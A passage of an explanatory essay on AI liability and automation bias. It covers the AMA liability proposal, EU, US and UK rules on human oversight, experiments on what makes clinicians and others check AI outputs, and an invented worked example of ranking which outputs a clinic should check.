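In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' group in the United States, called for laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended harms a patient. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and to publish their products' limitations and performance. The AMA wants hospitals and insurers that require doctors to use a product to share responsibility for any harm the product causes.

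The AMA's argument is strongest for errors a doctor cannot check. An AI might recommend a sensible treatment based on an outdated diagnosis or incomplete laboratory results, and the doctor may have no way to verify the data it used. If her hospital also requires her to use the system, she has little control over the risk. Holding her liable would make her what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

A broad liability shield would also cover errors that doctors could easily catch, such as the double dose of morphine. If the doctor who signed for that dose were not liable, she would have less reason to check it, and the child's family might have to sue a software company whose contract left the final decision to doctors. In an Alabama case over a death after heart screening, the court did not hold the software's developer liable because its licence had a similar term.

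The proposal also fits awkwardly with AMA policy that AI tools should work "at the direction of the treating physician", as reported in the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. If doctors want to direct the tools, they will find it hard to argue that they should not be responsible for how they do so. The AMA could reply that it wants protection only for doctors who use a product as intended. If intended use includes checking the output, a doctor who signs without reading would get no protection, and the proposal would be much easier to defend.

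Hospitals generally want developers to monitor how well the products perform, because flaws in such software can be hard for a hospital to find. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes extra monitoring after a product goes on sale unless the product's risk justifies it. Each position would leave more of the work or cost to someone else. When patients ask a chatbot at home, as Scott Winters says he did, no doctor or hospital shares the blame, so a dispute over the advice is between the user and the developer.

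### What does the law require?

Some recent laws and guidance deal directly with human supervision of machines, but they do so in different ways.

| | What it does | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Requires high-risk AI systems to allow effective human oversight | August 2026 in the original Act. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices |
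| EU Product Liability Directive | Makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, including software | Products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| FDA guidance on clinical decision support | Explains which software the agency regulates as a medical device | January 2026 |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Makes a company responsible for how an authorised self-driving car drives | The government plans to bring it fully into force in the second half of 2027 |

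Article 14 of the EU AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of this bias and can disregard or override the output. The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which addresses the complaint that employers set people impossible tasks. But awareness may not be enough, since planted errors misled even the trained doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars, which have their own EU safety rules.

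The Product Liability Directive comes closer to the view that manufacturers should be responsible for foreseeable misuse. Its preamble treats some lapses of concentration as foreseeable and states that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes a victim because a third party contributed to the harm. Under such a rule, Tesla might have had to pay all of the roughly $129 million in compensation for the Key Largo crash and then try to recover McGee's share from him. However, European courts usually award much smaller sums and rarely award punitive damages.

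**The FDA's guidance** covers which decision-support software can be sold without the agency's review, but does not settle who pays an injured patient. To be exempt under US law, software must, among other conditions, let clinicians examine the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software. In 2026 the FDA relaxed its approach to some products that offer only one recommendation, provided that only one option is medically appropriate. Both rules depend on clinicians being able to check recommendations, but neither ensures that they will. The FDA still regulates software that analyses medical images, such as software that marks tumours.

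The Automated Vehicles Act divides responsibility according to what the car can do. When an authorised self-driving feature is on, the person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives, and the company behind the feature is responsible instead. The person still has duties such as wearing a seat belt, and must take over if the car signals them to in good time. Someone using a Level 2 system is not immune, so a British driver who reached for his phone as McGee did would still be responsible for the driving. The Act also restricts marketing that could mislead people into thinking a car can drive itself.

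## What makes people check?

People seem to check more when they can see the evidence, when a signal marks doubtful answers, or when they have seen the system fail. Telling them they are responsible helps less reliably. A useful safeguard leads people to accept fewer wrong outputs without rejecting many more right ones, and takes little enough time that busy staff keep using it.

Measures can also backfire. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and counted seven in which a measure improved appropriate reliance, five in which it made reliance worse and six with no clear effect. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22.

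### Does responsibility make people careful?

In a 2000 flight simulation study by Skitka and colleagues, people who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions checked the automation more and made better decisions. A later experiment on hiring found no such benefit.

Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, asked 93 people, most of them students, to act as recruiters. A dashboard rated ten applicants for each of two jobs, and participants had up to ten minutes per job to pick the best five. The researchers built three mistakes into each set of ratings. Two applicants who lacked an essential requirement scored too high, and one scored too low because the dashboard did not recognise an academic title. Participants could find these mistakes only by opening the applicants' pages.

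One group read basic instructions. A second group also read that data protection law required them to verify the ratings, that the decision was their responsibility, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. A third group read that similar systems had made errors and that they should check all the relevant information.

| | Basic instructions | Told they were responsible | Warned about errors |
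|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 10.5 | 15.2 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of 5, first job | 4.10 | 4.16 | 4.39 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of 5, second job | 4.46 | 4.19 | 4.39 |
| Own rating of their decisions, out of 5 | 3.72 | 4.16 | 4.26 |

People who read that they were responsible felt more responsible but did not check significantly more. The warning about errors did increase checking. Spichak reports that it also led to better choices, but the differences in the number of suitable applicants chosen could be due to chance. The warned group rated its own decisions more highly than the group with basic instructions rated theirs, so the warning may have made people more confident without making them more accurate.

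Kupfer and colleagues suggest that responsibility helps when people answer for how they reach a decision, but not when they answer for its outcome. The two experiments don't fit this well, because the recruiters expected questions about their reasoning, while the people in the flight simulations answered for their results. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* also found that both kinds of accountability benefited people making forecasts.

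A likelier explanation is that the recruiters had less room to improve. Even those with basic instructions opened applicants' pages more than seven times on average for the first job, and they picked about four of the five suitable people. In a flight simulator, by contrast, people often miss a problem because they aren't looking at the gauge, and someone who feels accountable can fix that by looking. The experiment also had around 30 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a small benefit.

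Whether people check may also depend on whom they expect to answer to. The psychologist Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. He said people think more critically if they expect to answer to an audience they respect, don't know what that audience thinks, and feel no pressure to defend something they have already said or done. A questionnaire at the end of an experiment probably does little to make people feel accountable in this way.

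Other experiments on accountability had equally mixed results. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless they were held accountable. Accountability made no significant difference to the pilots in Mosier and colleagues' study. *The application of AI in digital HRM* (Malin, Fleiß and colleagues, 2024) reports a second hiring experiment, in which people who searched more of the applicants' information chose better. Reminding participants of their responsibility did not change that relationship.

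Holding people responsible also slows them down, and it can discourage checking. Of the 40 participants in León, Chiou and Wilkins's *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (2021), those who expected to justify their strategy took longer. A doctor who fears a malpractice suit may follow the AI more closely instead of checking it.

### Answering before the AI does

Cognitive forcing gives people something to compare the AI's answer with. A doctor who has written down "pneumonia" notices when the software says "heart failure", and has a reason to look again. If she sees the software's answer first, she may never think of pneumonia. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI models that look for security flaws in software, cites a 2021 finding by Buçinca and colleagues that cognitive forcing reduces over-reliance.

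The main drawback is time, because the person does the whole task before the AI contributes anything. The clerk with the invoices would have to read every amount herself, so the firm would gain little from the software. The method suits tasks that people can do quickly, or tasks where errors are serious enough to justify doing the work twice. A clinic could require it for only one case in ten, which would keep doctors in practice and show how often they and the software disagree.

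People who have committed to an answer may also cling to it when the AI is right. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from a study of an LLM that cites its sources. All 46 doctors answered each question before seeing the model's answer. They did not adopt the model's answer 36 per cent of the time when they had been wrong and it was right, and they gave up their own answer 35 per cent of the time when they had been right and it was wrong. No group saw the model's answer first, so the study cannot show whether seeing it first would have changed either figure.

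A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues tested doctors using AI as either a first or a second opinion. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in both orders doctors did better than with conventional resources, but did not clearly outperform the AI alone. This does not settle which order leads doctors to catch more of the AI's errors.

In some jobs, users may prefer to form their own view before seeing the AI's output. Kupfer and colleagues cite a hiring study by Langer and colleagues in which people who read the applications before seeing an automated ranking felt more capable and were more satisfied with their decisions than those who saw the ranking straight away.

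### When do explanations help?

An explanation helps people catch errors if checking it is easier than doing the task from scratch. Suppose an AI says that a 60-page contract lets the landlord raise the rent, and cites clause 14. The tenant can read that clause in a minute. If the AI instead says that contracts of this type usually allow increases, the tenant has to read all 60 pages to check, and the explanation may only make the answer sound more convincing.

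Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations can make people accept more wrong answers. But Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking easy enough. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* adds that people need a good reason to check the output.

In many jobs, an AI's explanation does not make its advice much easier to check. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments on hiring decisions with 1,403 students and personnel staff. Wrong advice made the participants' decisions worse, and explaining the advice did not stop them from following it.

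Clinicians had a similar problem with visual explanations. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which 457 US clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. When they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI, their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the AI had used did little to restore their accuracy. The highlighted areas indicate what influenced a prediction, but the clinician still has to work out whether the prediction is correct.

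Some explanations do contain a visible mistake. Bihorac describes a case from Qazi and colleagues' earlier trial of planted errors. A woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a treatable muscle disease. The AI suggested ALS instead and cited an electrical test of her muscles that was not in the doctors' case notes. A doctor who looked for the test result would have found it missing, which takes much less time than working out the diagnosis.

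The format of the explanation matters too. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* summarises a 2026 study by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues that compared several formats. Radiologists diagnosed most accurately when the model set out its reasoning step by step. When it gave a list of possible diagnoses, they were more likely to follow wrong suggestions, even though doctors are used to such lists. Step-by-step reasoning may give the reader more places to spot a mistake.

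### Does it help to show the evidence?

People are much more likely to read evidence that appears beside an answer than to follow a link to it. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people judged an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, participants could open two documents on the same screen. They then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

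About 64 per cent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. In earlier studies the researchers cite, between 10 and 28 per cent of people clicked on links to sources.

Half the AI's verdicts were wrong. Participants accepted 73.4 per cent of the right verdicts and 35.7 per cent of the wrong ones, so they could often tell the difference. They also sent about a quarter of the right verdicts for unnecessary research. Sessions averaged half an hour, including the instructions and questionnaires, or just under four minutes per claim. That is slow for someone with hundreds of answers to check, but reasonable for a newspaper about to publish a claim.

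All participants could open the documents, so the experiment cannot show how many more errors they would have accepted without that access. One group read the AI's reasons for its verdict, another read why the AI was more or less certain, and a third got no real explanation. The three groups were about equally likely to use wrong verdicts. But the two groups with explanations opened fewer documents, so a good explanation can replace some of the checking it was supposed to encourage.

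Evidence can also mislead people who do read it. In Chanda and colleagues' study, each doctor answered 16 questions about skin conditions. They then saw the LLM's answers with citations, judged whether each citation supported the answer, and could revise their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 mistakes but replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. The table covers only the cases in which following or rejecting the advice could have made a difference.

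| | A citation seemed to support the AI | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, AI right: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, AI wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Doctors had good reason to take the citations seriously, because the LLM was right far more often when a citation supported its answer. But when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, about two-thirds of the doctors who had been right gave up their own answer. These figures come from only 48 cases, and the researchers did not control which citations looked convincing. Doctors who were already inclined to believe the answer may also have been more likely to think the citation supported it.

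### Do confidence signals help?

A confidence signal saves time if it directs people to the answers most likely to be wrong. But people follow even useless signals. Warren and colleagues chose their claims so that the AI's stated certainty was unrelated to whether it was right. Participants still used 62.6 per cent of its verdicts when the certainty was high and 46.5 per cent when it was low.

A single accuracy figure for the whole system does not help much either, because users cannot tell from it which answers to doubt. In a study of 272 people, *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) compared five ways of describing an AI's performance. Learning the AI's overall accuracy did not improve people's decisions. They decided better when they saw its results on similar earlier cases, especially when the AI was confident but wrong, though they did not report understanding the system any better.

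*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes the Lahore trial, in which three of ChatGPT's six recommendations contained planted errors. The trial tested two signals together by showing doctors in the treatment group ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a rating and a coloured light for each recommendation.

The light's colour depended on the average confidence rating that three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) gave the recommendation. It was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100 per cent, and green only at 100 per cent. For example, if ChatGPT is right 80 per cent of the time, ratings of 50, 60 and 70 per cent give a red light, and ratings of 85, 90 and 95 per cent give an orange one.

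Doctors who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score covers all six cases, so the gain could come from rejecting more of the errors, making better use of the sound advice, or both. The trial also does not show how much each signal contributed, though Wang's results suggest that the lights contributed more than the general accuracy figure. Producing the lights takes computer time but adds very little to the doctor's work.

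The lights may work less well in a real clinic. The researchers themselves wrote the errors into the recommendations, and other models may easily spot such errors. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, the other models may make the same one and rate the answer highly, so a doctor would see a reassuring light next to a wrong diagnosis.

### Practising on known errors

Seeing a system fail seems to change people's behaviour more than hearing that it might. In process-control experiments that Kupfer and colleagues describe, people who saw the system make mistakes during training checked it more afterwards than people who had not.

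A practice session for the children's ward in the morphine example might show a doctor 20 proposed doses, three of them wrong because of a mix-up between pounds and kilograms. She would learn that the software makes mistakes and which mistake to look for. Someone has to tell her which wrong doses she missed. The students with the persistently wrong chatbot likewise became warier of it only after they learned the right answers.

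People can check an answer and then accept it, so practice doesn't have to make them reject more right answers. It takes staff away from their work, and each extra check afterwards takes time. The practice may also leave them unprepared for errors unlike the ones they practised on.

### What can an employer do?

An employer can keep testing staff after the training ends. Kupfer and colleagues suggest building deliberate errors into a system and pointing out the ones people miss. Their experiment did not test this as a workplace measure, but the practice experiments give some reason to think it would help. In a hospital, the software would have to withdraw each planted error before anyone could act on it.

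Planting errors also lets a hospital measure what share of errors staff catch, which it cannot learn from ordinary records. If it plants 20 errors in a month and staff catch 14, the best estimate is 70 per cent, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 88 per cent. The hospital would need to plant far more errors to compare one doctor with another.

The evidence for **recording reasons** is weaker. The recruiters who expected questions about their reasoning did not check significantly more than the others. If people have to give reasons only when they overrule the system, accepting its answer is easier, as it is for the specialist who has to justify ignoring a flag on a harmless thyroid cyst. An employer could avoid this by asking for a short reason either way, but only for decisions important enough to justify the paperwork.

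**Time set aside for review** is necessary when a check takes several minutes, but people may not use it for checking. Rosbach and colleagues review experiments on whether time pressure increases automation bias, and the results are mixed. Tech Policy Press argues that productivity targets turn careful review into routine acceptance. If that is right, an employer who sets aside ten minutes for checking should also lower the target by the amount of work normally done in ten minutes.

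**Limits on what the system does** can remove the need for some checks. Spichak describes how researchers who tested AI on knee scans studied where it went wrong, then adjusted it to give it fewer opportunities to mislead clinicians. A hospital could similarly switch off fracture software for children if it often misreads their scans, but doctors would also lose its correct readings for those patients. Some cars lock drivers out of the driver-assistance system if they ignore repeated warnings.

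### Which outputs should a clinic check?

Even with good measures in place, a clinic rarely has time to check every AI output. In an invented example, staff have 60 minutes a day to check four kinds of output. The manager scores the harm from each kind of error from 1 (a wasted phone call) to 100 (a dangerous overdose).

| Output | Number a day | Share wrong | Harm if an error gets through | Share of errors a check catches | Minutes per check | Harm prevented per minute |
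|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug doses | 40 | 1% | 100 | 90% | 1 | 0.90 |
| Suggested diagnoses | 10 | 10% | 60 | 50% | 6 | 0.50 |
| Visit notes | 60 | 5% | 5 | 80% | 2 | 0.10 |
| Appointment letters | 50 | 4% | 1 | 95% | 0.5 | 0.08 |

The last column multiplies the share wrong, the harm and the share caught, then divides by the minutes. For doses, that is 0.01 × 100 × 0.9 ÷ 1, or 0.90. Checking everything would take just over four hours, so the clinic should check the outputs with the highest figures in this column first, and continue until the hour runs out.

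In an hour, the manager can check all 40 doses (40 minutes), three diagnoses (18 minutes) and one visit note (2 minutes), which prevents about 45 points of harm a day. Checking all ten diagnoses instead would take the whole hour and prevent only 30 points, even though diagnoses are wrong ten times as often as doses.

Seven diagnoses a day still go unchecked, and they now account for most of the remaining harm from unchecked outputs and missed errors. The clinic can improve on this by making the checks quicker or better aimed:

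- If the software shows the relevant evidence beside each diagnosis, and this cuts a check from six minutes to three, staff can check all ten diagnoses and 30 of the doses. That prevents 57 points.
- If a warning light marks three of the ten diagnoses, and those three contain 70 per cent of the errors, staff can check those three and all 40 doses. That also prevents about 57 points.

Either change helps about as much as 24 more minutes of checking diagnoses at the old speed. The ranking leaves out errors of omission, such as a drug interaction the software failed to flag, because these produce no output to check. Staff would have to find them by examining patients and reading their records.

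The clinic should also spend a few minutes checking randomly chosen outputs. Dropping the third diagnosis and the visit note from the original plan would free eight minutes but prevent about 3 fewer points of harm. Staff could use that time to check four random visit notes a day, or 80 in a month of 20 working days. At the assumed error rate, they would expect to find about three errors. If they found ten, the manager would have good reason to think the software had got worse and to redo the ranking.
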